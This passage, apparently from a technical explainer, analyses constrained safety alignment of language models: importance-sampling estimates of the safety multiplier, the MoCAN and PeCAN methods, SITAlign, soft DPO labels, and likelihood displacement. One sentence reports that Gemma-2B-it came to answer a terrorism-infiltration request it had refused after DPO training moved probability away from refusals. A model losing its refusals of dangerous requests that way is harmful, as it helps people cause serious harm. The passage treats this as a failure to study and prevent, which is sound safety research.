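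The next table shows the effect in the three-response example with $b=0.5$, assuming enough prompts that only the number of responses matters.

| Responses per prompt | Ceiling on predicted gain | Predicted gain at the true $\lambda^*$ | Estimated multiplier | True gain at that multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | – |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.38 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
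| Unlimited | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

With two responses per prompt, a developer who asks for a gain of 0.5 gets a policy that gains 1.09, refuses 48% of the time instead of 28%, and has an objective of 0.21 instead of 0.919. A margin of 1 would look impossible, although the real limit is 1.8. A multiplier that keeps growing can therefore mean that the sample is too small, and the developer can check this by sampling more responses per prompt.

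*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure that answers a prompt by drawing $n$ responses from the reference model and picking one at random using softmax weights. With the weights above, the average safety of the chosen response equals the expected value of the plug-in average with $I=n$. The plug-in formula therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average safety of a different policy, which chooses among only $I$ responses.

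Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that this resampled policy's KL divergence from the reference model is never larger than the true tilted policy's. A small sample therefore understates how far the tilted policy moves from the reference model.

The size of the error comes from the logarithm in the dual function. A logarithm is concave, so the log of a sample average is too low on average, even though the sample average itself is unbiased. Expanding to second order for one prompt gives

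$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\widehat Z_\lambda(x)\big]\approx\ln Z_\lambda(x)-\frac{\chi^2(x)}{2I},\qquad \chi^2(x)=\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The estimated dual function is therefore too low by about $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\chi^2(x)]/(2I)$. Adding prompts does not reduce this error, because every prompt's logarithm has the same kind of bias. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives the error in the predicted gain:

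$$-\frac1I\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}\left(\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,g(x,y)\right)\right].$$

In the example, this is $-0.405/I$ at $\lambda^*$. For four responses it predicts a gain of 0.40, close to the exact 0.38.

The covariance also determines the direction of the error. When the margin is large and positive, the responses that gain the most probability tend to be the safest, so a small sample underestimates the safety gain and makes the multiplier too large, which is conservative. When the margin is negative, the responses that gain the most probability can be helpful but unsafe, and the multiplier can be too small. In the example with $b=-0.5$, the correct multiplier is 0.23. With two responses per prompt, the predicted loss of safety from training for reward alone is only 0.39, so the search returns zero. The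 true loss is 0.73, which breaks the constraint.

A developer can check for this bias without sampling new responses by repeating the estimate with half the responses to each prompt. If the error is proportional to $1/I$, doubling the full-sample estimate and subtracting the half-sample estimate removes the error. With four and two responses per prompt, this gives $2\times0.385-0.251=0.519$, much closer to 0.5 than either estimate. The correction fails if the sample is so small that the weights fall mostly on one response per prompt, because the error is then no longer proportional to $1/I$.

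### Effective sample size

If a few responses carry most of the weight, a large sample is worth much less than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which for prompt $k$ is

$$\text{ESS}_k=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_{ki}^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $I$ when all weights are the same and 1 when a single response has all the weight. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the measure to a 1992 report by Kong and gives its common interpretation as the number of samples from the target distribution that would give equally precise results. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) approximates it as $I/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. In the three-response example at $\lambda^*$, $1+\chi^2$ is 1.18, so 128 responses give about the same precision as 109 drawn from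 the tilted policy.

This measure ignores bias, but the squared bias can easily exceed the variance from sampling responses once there are more prompts than responses per prompt. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) describes the usual justification for ignoring bias, which is that its square shrinks like $1/N^2$ while the variance shrinks only like $1/N$. That justification fails here because averaging over $K$ prompts, with $I$ responses each, reduces the variance to order $1/(KI)$ but leaves the squared bias at order $1/I^2$.

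Effective sample size also does not depend on the quantity being averaged. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that it therefore cannot fully describe an estimator's performance for any particular function. For example, if the few heavily weighted responses have the same safety score, the estimated gain can be accurate despite a small effective sample size.

A worse problem is that the weights don't reflect responses missing from the sample. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous prompt once in 1,000 attempts, and the tilted policy refuses half the time. A sample of 128 responses from the model contains no refusal 88% of the time. If the sampled responses all have equal scores, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 128, the maximum.

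### How many responses are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a rule based on KL divergence. In many settings, the number of samples that is both necessary and sufficient is about

$$\exp\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

taken separately for each prompt. Their results cover the self-normalized estimate used here. With far fewer samples than this, there are functions whose true average is near zero but whose estimated average is almost always 1.

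This rule requires fewer samples than one based on variance. For example, reweighting the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses to represent a coin with a 70% chance of heads takes about 3,700 samples under the KL rule and about 2.8 million under the variance rule. The KL figure is never larger because $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}\le1+\chi^2$, an inequality in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020).

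The rule gives only an order of magnitude. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the theorem to derive an error term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that their error bounds may be loose, so the error may be smaller in practice.

The theorem also has a condition that the short form omits. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact bounds, which include it. Under the target distribution, the logarithm of the weight must usually be close to its average, the KL divergence. The refusal example violates this condition because half the tilted policy's responses are refusals, whose probability has risen about 500-fold, and the other half are responses whose probability has halved. The KL divergence is 2.76, so the short form gives 16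 samples, but seeing refusals reliably takes more than 1,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis use an example with the same structure to show that checks on the weights can fail.

For a sample of 128, the rule means that the KL divergence should be well below $\ln128=4.85$ on each prompt. Phan and colleagues study an estimate of this divergence that uses only the weights:

$$\widehat D_{\text{KL}}=\ln I+\sum_i w_{ki}\ln w_{ki}.$$

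The divergence estimate lies between 0 and $\ln I$, so with 128 responses it cannot exceed 4.85, however far the tilted policy has moved. They prove that its expected value exceeds the true divergence by less than $\ln2\approx0.69$. An average near the maximum is therefore good evidence that the policy has moved too far for the sample. A low average is weaker evidence that the sample is large enough, as the missing refusals show.

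Chatterjee and Diaconis distrust checks that depend on importance sampling. They prefer to track the largest weight's expected share of the total, and suggest a threshold of 0.01. With 128 responses, that share is at least $1/128\approx0.008$, so only nearly equal weights could pass. A developer would need many more responses or a looser threshold.

### The effect of a small β

A smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more unequal. If the combined scores $r+\lambda g$ of a prompt's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy is $1/(2\beta^2)$. Halving $\beta$ therefore quadruples the divergence and raises the required number of responses to the fourth power.

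| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Responses needed, by the exponential rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ |

The last row exaggerates the difficulty, because real scores do not have the unbounded tail of a normal distribution. If 1% of the reference model's responses share the highest combined score, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\ln100=4.6$, and a few hundred responses are enough. In the three-response example, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the effective sample size of 128 responses only from 109 to 54. The number of responses needed therefore depends on how often the reference model produces the responses that the tilted policy favors.

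*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a guarantee without assuming a particular distribution. If the combined scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the resampled one is at most

$$\frac1I\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac1{2\beta}\Big).$$

For $\beta=1$ this is $0.27/I$, so a few responses are enough. For $\beta=0.1$ it is about $5{,}500/I$, so 128 responses give no useful guarantee.

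Huang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ with safety scores spread over roughly −20 to 20 across all prompts. At this $\beta$, a response that leads the others by even 1 point in combined score gets almost all the softmax weight. This probably happens on many prompts, so the estimate becomes the average safety of the best of 128 responses. Choosing the best of $n$ moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 3.86 for $n=128$. If the true tilted policy is further away, the predicted gain is for a policy that has moved less. The trained models still came close to the predicted margins, perhaps because training does not reach the exact tilted policy either.

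### The test of sample size

Huang and colleagues tested how the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt affect the estimated multiplier at each of their eight margins. They first varied the number of prompts up to 1,000, with 128 responses to each. For reasonably large margins, the estimate was stable from about 600 prompts. They then kept 1,000 prompts and varied the number of responses. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate was too large, especially for large margins. They conclude that developers should worry more about the number of responses than about the number of prompts.

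The bias formula predicts this pattern. Using too few prompts causes random errors in either direction, which shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of prompts. If the gain on individual prompts has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the average is 0.20 points with 600 prompts and 0.16 with 1,000. The error from sampling too few responses is instead in the same direction on each prompt.

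The test does not establish that 128 responses are enough. Nobody knows the true multiplier, so a stable curve shows only that the estimate has stopped changing much. An error proportional to $1/I$ falls by just 22% between 100 and 128 responses, so the curve can look flat while most of the bias remains. A run with 500 or 1,000 responses per prompt would be a stronger test. The test also covers only one reference model, one pair of scoring models and one $\beta$.

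### From multiplier error to margin error

An error in $\lambda$ matters only because it changes the policy. The second derivative of the dual function is the rate at which average safety rises with $\lambda$, so a small error $\Delta\lambda$ changes the safety gain by about $D''(\lambda^*)\,\Delta\lambda$.

The curvatures estimated earlier from Huang and colleagues' predictions were 7.4 for multipliers between 0.35 and 0.50, and 1.1 between 1.25 and 2.0. An error of 0.1 in $\lambda$ therefore changes average safety by about 0.74 points in the first range and 0.11 in the second. The multiplier is hardest to estimate at large margins, but an error of a given size changes safety least there, so a plot of estimated multipliers makes the problem look worse than it is.

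The same flatness makes it harder to find the multiplier. An error of 0.2 points in the predicted gain shifts $\lambda$ by about 0.03 in the first range and 0.18 in the second.

The curvature cancels out of the error in the safety constraint. The search stops at the multiplier where the predicted gain equals $b$, so if training reaches the tilted policy, that policy misses the margin by exactly the error in the predicted gain at that multiplier. With two responses per prompt in the table above, the predicted gain at 1.51 is 0.50 and the true gain is 1.09, so the policy overshoots the margin by 0.59. A developer can check for this error without any training by sampling a second, larger set of responses and estimating the gain again at the chosen $\lambda$.

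### SITAlign

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that computes a new multiplier for every token as the model generates text, so a user can change the safety threshold without retraining the model.

At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens and estimates the reward and safety score of the finished response for each, using sampled continuations from a baseline model. It then solves a small version of the constrained problem, in which the policy chooses among tokens instead of complete responses. The constraint applies at every step of every response, so extra safety on one prompt cannot make up for a loss on another.

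The dual function has the same log-exponential form as before, but running an iterative search at every token would be too slow. SITAlign instead uses a quadratic approximation around $\lambda=0$, whose minimum has a formula. Let $Q$ be the estimated final safety score of a candidate token, $\bar b$ the threshold, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average under the baseline model. With one constraint and a KL coefficient of 1, the published formula reduces to

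$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\bar b-\mathbb{E}[Q]}{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}\Big\}.$$

The curvature of the dual function is a variance, so the denominator should be too. The derivation has the average square in the denominator instead, because it expands the normalizing sum rather than its logarithm. It also sets that sum to 1 at $\lambda=0$, which leaves out the effect of the reward.

The formula's estimate therefore depends on where zero falls on the safety scale. Suppose the candidates' scores have a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of 3, and the threshold is −12. The formula gives $3/234\approx0.013$. Adding 15 to every score and to the threshold leaves the problem unchanged, but the formula now gives $3/9\approx0.33$. This matters for the published experiments, where harmlessness scores range from −36 to 0.

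The error bound for the approximate multiplier does not reflect such mistakes, because its proof replaces the distance between the approximate and true multipliers with the largest size a multiplier can have. The bound therefore does not shrink as the approximation improves.

In the experiments, SITAlign had to match or beat the baseline's harmlessness in at least 50% of GPT-4's comparisons. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it met this requirement, and its rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of multi-objective decoding, which combines the goals with fixed weights. Multi-objective decoding scored higher on harmlessness. Of the several thresholds tested, −12 gave the 50% rate. Adjusting the threshold can compensate for an inaccurate multiplier, so the experiment supports the resulting trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness but does not show that the formula finds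 $\lambda^*$.

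## One preference fit using reward and safety models

After finding $\lambda^*$, Huang and colleagues train a network to behave like the tilted policy, using a single DPO fit on preference labels that they generate from the scores. They call the whole procedure MoCAN, for model-based constrained alignment via dualization. It is "model-based" because it needs an existing reward model and safety model.

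### The algorithm

1. Start with a reference model, a set of prompts, a reward model $r$, a safety model $g$, the KL coefficient $\beta$ and the margin $b$.
2. Estimate $\lambda^*$ from scored responses of the reference model, as in the previous section.
3. Label pairs of responses using the combined score $r+\lambda^*g$, and run DPO on the labeled pairs.

Only the third step trains the language model. It draws a random label for each pair, with Bradley-Terry probabilities:

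$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_0)\big),\qquad s=r+\lambda^*g.$$

Huang and colleagues call such a label a pseudo-preference because it comes from a formula instead of a person. The pairs can come from the reference model or an existing dataset. The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs, with pseudo-preferences replacing the human labels.

The dual function uses the slack $h$, but the labels can use $g$. The combined scores $r+\lambda^*h$ and $r+\lambda^*g$ differ by $\lambda^*(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]+b)$, which is the same for every response and so cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The margin therefore affects training only through $\lambda^*$.

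The dual function and the DPO loss must use the same KL coefficient $\beta$. In the three-response example, $\lambda^*=0.959$ is correct for $\beta=1$. Training with that multiplier but $\beta=0.5$ would raise average safety by 0.84 instead of the required 0.5.

### Why the labels are random

At $\lambda^*=0.959$, the combined scores in the example are 1.041 for the full answer, 1.959 for the cautious answer and 1.918 for a refusal. The cautious answer scores 0.918 higher than the full answer, so it wins a comparison between the two with probability $p=\sigma(0.918)=0.71$.

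To see what the network learns from this pair, write $m$ for the score gap that its probabilities imply:

$$m=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{cautious})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{cautious})}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{full})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{full})}.$$

The DPO loss is $-\ln\sigma(m)$ when the cautious answer wins and $-\ln\sigma(-m)$ when it loses. The expected loss and its slope are

$$\ell(m)=-p\ln\sigma(m)-(1-p)\ln\sigma(-m),\qquad \ell'(m)=\sigma(m)-p.$$

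The slope is zero when $\sigma(m)=p$, which means $m=0.918$, so the network learns the score difference. With $\beta=1$, this multiplies the odds of the cautious answer against the full one by $e^{0.918}=2.50$, from 0.6 to the tilted policy's odds of 1.50.

If the higher-scoring response instead always wins, then $p=1$ and the slope is negative for every $m$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite score difference. The KL penalty also stops working, because the log-ratios go to infinity for any $\beta$. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as overfitting that ignores the KL term.

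In the example, the cautious answer has the highest combined score for every multiplier between 0.5 and 1. If the higher-scoring answer were always labeled as preferred, the cautious answer would win every comparison throughout that range, and training to convergence would give it probability 1. Computing $\lambda^*$ more precisely within the range would therefore not change the policy. Average safety would rise by 0.8, more than required, while the objective would be −0.204 instead of 0.919. Just above $\lambda=1$, the policy would switch to always refusing.

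Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It is the squared distance between the log-ratio difference and $1/(2\beta)$, so even certain labels lead to a finite gap. But IPO has a different optimal policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO maximizes the probability of winning comparisons instead of a score. With random labels, its target for the pair above is $m=p-\tfrac12=0.21$, not 0.918. Replacing DPO with IPO in MoCAN would therefore make the computed $\lambda^*$ the wrong multiplier.

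### Soft labels

Random labels have the right average but add noise. Using the probability $p$ itself as a soft label avoids this noise and amounts to minimizing $\ell(m)$ directly. The minimizer stays the same because $\ell(m)$ is the expected loss under random labels. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses this substitution to train a language model from a reward model and calls it preference distillation.

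At the start of training, $m=0$, so a random label for the pair above gives a slope of −0.5 with probability 0.71 and +0.5 with probability 0.29. The soft label always gives −0.21, the probability-weighted average of the two. The standard deviation of the random slope is 0.45, about twice the magnitude of that average.

Drawing only one label per pair causes a worse problem than slow training. A large network can memorize the labels, and the gap for a memorized pair then grows without limit, just as it does when the label is certain. Random labels give the correct gap only if the network has to average over many similar pairs, or if the developer redraws the labels during training. A soft label sets a finite target for each pair separately. MoCAN already computes $p$ for every pair, so soft labels would require no extra computation.

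Some methods with soft labels lose the correct target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses a weighted geometric average of the two responses' likelihoods, which multiplies the gap in the loss by $2p-1$. Ties have no effect on training, but for any other pair the loss keeps falling as the gap grows to infinity.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) mixes soft labels with the original hard labels, so the winning response's target becomes $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha$. Keeping some weight $\alpha$ on the hard labels worked better in its experiments. That makes sense when the hard labels come from separate preference data and contain information the preference model missed. In MoCAN, both kinds of label would come from the same scores, so mixing would only distort the target. For example, if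 the cautious answer won and $\alpha=0.5$, its target would rise from 0.71 to 0.86.

Even correct soft labels give little information about large score differences. A difference of 10 gives $p=0.99995$. If the network has reached a gap of 5, the slope of the loss is only −0.007, so it learns the rest very slowly. Such differences are probably common in MoCAN's experiments, where safety scores range from about −20 to 20. The small $\beta$ also makes the target harder to reach, since at $\beta=0.1$ even the difference of 0.918 requires the odds to change by a factor of about 9,700.

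An alternative is to fit $m$ to the score difference $s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_0)$ by least-squares regression. The target is still the tilted policy, and the slope does not vanish for large differences. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study such methods, called reward distillation, in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They prove that the error can shrink faster than with DPO because there is no label noise.

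### Conditions for recovering the tilted policy

Huang and colleagues base their claim that the fit recovers the tilted policy on a result by Azar and colleagues. That result requires enough labeled pairs, pairs that link all the responses that matter, and a network that can represent every policy.

In the three-response example, pairs of full and cautious answers fix the odds between those two at 1.50. If no pair includes a refusal, the loss is the same whether the model refuses 28% of the time or 90%. Adding pairs of cautious answers and refusals determines the refusal rate. Pairs of full answers and refusals are unnecessary because the odds between those two follow from the other two odds.

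Under these conditions, the minimizer does not depend on how often each pair occurs, because the network can meet the target for every gap at once. The pairs can therefore come from a dataset that another model produced. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) confirms that DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same optimum with unlimited data, exact optimization, and models that can represent both the true reward and the best policy.

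### Networks that cannot represent the target

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the network cannot meet all the targets, DPO looks for the best compromise, weighting each pair by the number of times it was compared.

Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each probability 1/3. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best one. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ because the first is better. With $\beta=1$, it settles near $\theta=1$, where the best response has probability 0.09 and the average reward is 1.85, down from 2 before training.

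This happens with unlimited data, exact optimization and a reference model that covers every response. If most comparisons were between the first two responses, DPO would move $\theta$ in the right direction. Maximizing the penalized reward directly, which is the goal of reinforcement learning, cannot reduce average reward if the reward model is accurate.

The problem also applies to MoCAN, with the combined score in place of the reward. Accurate scoring models and an exact $\lambda^*$ do not prevent it, because it arises in the policy fit. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for a misspecification of size $\gamma$, DPO has a bias at least proportional to $\gamma$, while reinforcement learning with a flexible enough reward model has an error of order $\gamma^2$. When the reward model is too limited, both methods degrade at similar rates. A developer could instead train on $r+\lambda^*g$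 with PPO, but would lose the simplicity of a supervised fit.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable correction to the score of each response in the training pairs. A penalty restricts these corrections to changes in reward that would leave the policy found by direct maximization unchanged. The corrections can then account for the part of the reward that the network cannot express.

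They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They did not test a safety constraint. Their theory also assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the theory offers less assurance at MoCAN's value of 0.1.

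### Pairs that miss important responses

A dataset can contain every response and still have too few examples of the important ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) measures coverage by the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ over responses from a policy $\pi$, where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the data. Global coverage requires this average to stay below some limit for every policy, while partial coverage requires this only for the best policy.

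In the three-response example, if the reference model produces the pairs, the average is 1.18 for the tilted policy and 5 for a policy that always refuses. In the earlier case, where the reference model refuses once in 1,000 attempts and the tilted policy refuses half the time, the average is about 250. Only about 54 of 27,000 pairs would then contain a refusal, and the rest would provide no direct evidence about how often to refuse.

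Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from preferences between the starting model's responses needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a related measure of coverage. Their remedy is on-policy DPO, which trains on a batch of pairs, samples new pairs from the improved model, and repeats, so each new batch contains more of the responses that matter. This takes on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ comparisons in total, whichever is larger, where $R$ bounds the distance to the target in parameter space. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ give 100,000 comparisons for the fixed dataset and about 3,900 for on-policy DPO. The proof covers only a simple class of policies with fixed features, but new samples also worked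 better in their experiments on language models.

On-policy training suits MoCAN because the scoring models can label new pairs without human annotators. The multiplier can stay fixed, so only the policy fit is repeated. However, each round must measure log-ratios against the original reference model. If every round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the exponent in the reweighting is $K$ times too large after $K$ rounds. Two such rounds have the same effect as halving $\beta$, which raises the safety gain from 0.5 to 0.84 in the three-response example.

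### Falling likelihood of preferred responses

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not on either probability alone. Suppose both responses start with probability 0.3, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the other to 0.01. The preferred response is now five times as likely as the other, so the loss has fallen. But responses outside the pair now have 94% of the probability, up from 40%. Researchers call a drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement".

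*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply after DPO, on both training and test data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO moved probability away from refusals.

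A response's probability can fall even when training is working correctly. In the three-response example with $\lambda=0$, the cautious answer has a higher reward than a refusal and usually wins that comparison, but its correct probability still falls from 0.30 to 0.17 because the full answer gains more. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) suggests that such falls are part of learning broad skills, because the policy has to spread probability over more kinds of good answer. That may explain some of the falls in general training, but it does not make the Gemma result acceptable. Whether a fall is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability. For MoCAN, a developer can check this by sampling from the trained model and scoring the responses.

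One likely cause is that responses share the same network parameters. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step on one pair also raised the likelihood of responses similar to the preferred one. With many pairs in the training set, their updates interfered with each other. Pairs of similar responses seem especially prone to displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes a remedy that measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses are and drops the most problematic pairs. This can work better than adding ordinary training on the preferred responses.

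Soft labels should also help when similar responses have similar scores. The scores of the cautious answer and the refusal differ by only 0.041, so the soft label is 0.51 and the initial update is tiny. A random label would push the pair apart about 50 times as hard, in one direction or the other.

### Computing cost

Huang and colleagues trained each 7-billion-parameter model in about 15 hours on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. Each run made three passes over the training pairs in batches of 16, for a total of roughly 5,100 updates.

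The paper does not break down the 15 hours into sampling, scoring and training. Sampling and scoring are done once for all margins, but each margin requires its own training run. If training took all 15 hours, the eight margins in the experiments took about 120 hours of training.

Huang and colleagues report a saving of at least 25% over earlier methods but give little evidence for it. Their comparison includes constrained RLHF (an alternating method by Moskovitz and colleagues), Safe RLHF and Constrained DPO.

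| Method | Graphics processor | Hours per run | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | A6000, 48 GB | 15 | Reported by Huang and colleagues |
| Constrained RLHF | A100 | 20 | Reported by Moskovitz and colleagues |
| Safe RLHF | Not reported | 40–60 | Estimated by Huang and colleagues |
| Constrained DPO | A100, 40 GB | Not reported | None |

Nobody ran the four methods on the same task and machine. The 25% is the difference between 15 and 20 hours, which come from separate projects with different data and hardware. The A100 is the faster processor, which favors MoCAN. For Safe RLHF, Huang and colleagues multiplied the 20 hours by two to three to allow for a much larger dataset.

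The stronger argument that MoCAN saves time is that it needs fewer training runs. A fit with a hand-picked weight takes as long as MoCAN's, so trying five weights would take about 75 hours. MoCAN replaces that search with one round of sampling and scoring.

Updating the multiplier during training need not require more passes over the data. The iterative method of Zhang and colleagues divides the same number of passes among several multipliers, with one pass for each. However, each update requires extra generation, because the current model must produce 64 new responses to each of 600 prompts, or 38,400 in all.

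## The version that uses preference data only

A developer may have neither of the scoring models that MoCAN needs. Huang and colleagues therefore give a second version, PeCAN (preference-based constrained alignment via dualization). It needs only pairs of responses in which people have labeled the more helpful response and the safer one. Two language models trained with DPO replace the scoring models.

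### The algorithm

1. Run DPO on the helpfulness labels to get a helpfulness-trained model $\pi_r$. Separately, run DPO on the safety labels to get a safety-trained model $\pi_g$. Both runs start from the reference model and use the same $\beta$.
2. Sample responses from the reference model and record the log-probability of each one under all three models.
3. Find $\lambda^*$ by minimizing the dual function, written in terms of these log-probabilities.
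4. Generate pseudo-preferences for the pairs in the dataset and run DPO on them, as in MoCAN.

PeCAN takes $m+2$ training runs with $m$ constraints. With one constraint, it takes three runs, two preliminary and one final. The preliminary models do not depend on the margin, so eight margins would take ten runs, compared with eight for MoCAN.

That comparison leaves out the training of MoCAN's scoring models. A developer could use the same labels to train a reward model and a safety model and then run MoCAN, for a total of three training runs, the same number as PeCAN. PeCAN therefore saves training mainly when suitable DPO models already exist.

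### Implied scores

If each preliminary model is the exact optimum for its own labels, the closed form for a single reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z_r(x),\qquad
g(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_g(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z_g(x).$$

The log-ratio terms are the implied scores, which differ from the true scores only by a constant for each prompt. The next table lists them for the three-response example with $\beta=1$.

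| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_r$ | $\pi_g$ | Implied reward | Implied safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.074 | 0.450 | −1.907 |
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.329 | −0.550 | 0.093 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.597 | −1.550 | 1.093 |

The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so each implied reward is 1.550 too low. The true safety scores are −1, 1 and 2, and each implied safety score is 0.907 too low. The differences between responses are correct, so the pseudo-preferences are also correct.

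### The dual function without scores

Substituting the implied safety score into the slack gives

$$h(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_g(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta d-b+\beta\big(\ln Z_g(x)-\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_g(x)]\big),$$

where

$$d=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi_g}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_g).$$

The KL divergence from the reference model to the safety-trained model appears in the reference average of the safety score. This divergence is an average over the reference model's responses, whereas the KL penalty averages over the new policy's. One can therefore estimate $d$ as an unweighted average over responses sampled from the reference model.

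Putting the implied scores into the dual function gives

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\left(\frac{\pi_g(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}\right]\right]+\lambda(\beta d-b)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_r(x)].$$

Neither unknown constant affects the minimizer. For each prompt, the safety constant contributes $\lambda\beta(\ln Z_g(x)-\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_g(x)])$, which averages to zero over prompts. The reward constant does not depend on $\lambda$, so it shifts the curve up or down without changing which $\lambda$ minimizes it.

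In the example, $d=0.707$. The full answer's slack is $-1.907+0.707-0.5=-1.7$, as before, and the search again finds $\lambda^*=0.959$. Leaving out $d$ would raise the required safety gain from 0.5 to 1.207.

The same quantities show whether a margin is achievable. The safety-trained model's own gain in implied safety is

$$\beta\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_g\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_g)\big),$$

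which is $0.541+0.707=1.248$ in the example. Any smaller margin is strictly feasible, because the safety-trained model itself exceeds it.

The estimated multiplier is also unaffected by one common side effect of DPO. If safety training lowers the log-probability of every sampled response to a prompt by the same amount, the first term of $D(\lambda)$ falls and $\lambda\beta d$ rises to offset it.

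Huang and colleagues note that one can also average over responses from $\pi_r$, because multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives $\pi_r$. This helps when $\lambda^*$ is small and the final policy stays close to the helpfulness-trained model. In the example, however, 128 responses from $\pi_r$ have an effective sample size of only about 43, compared with 109 for responses from the reference model.

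### The optimum as a product of models

The tilted policy now has a form with no scores in it:

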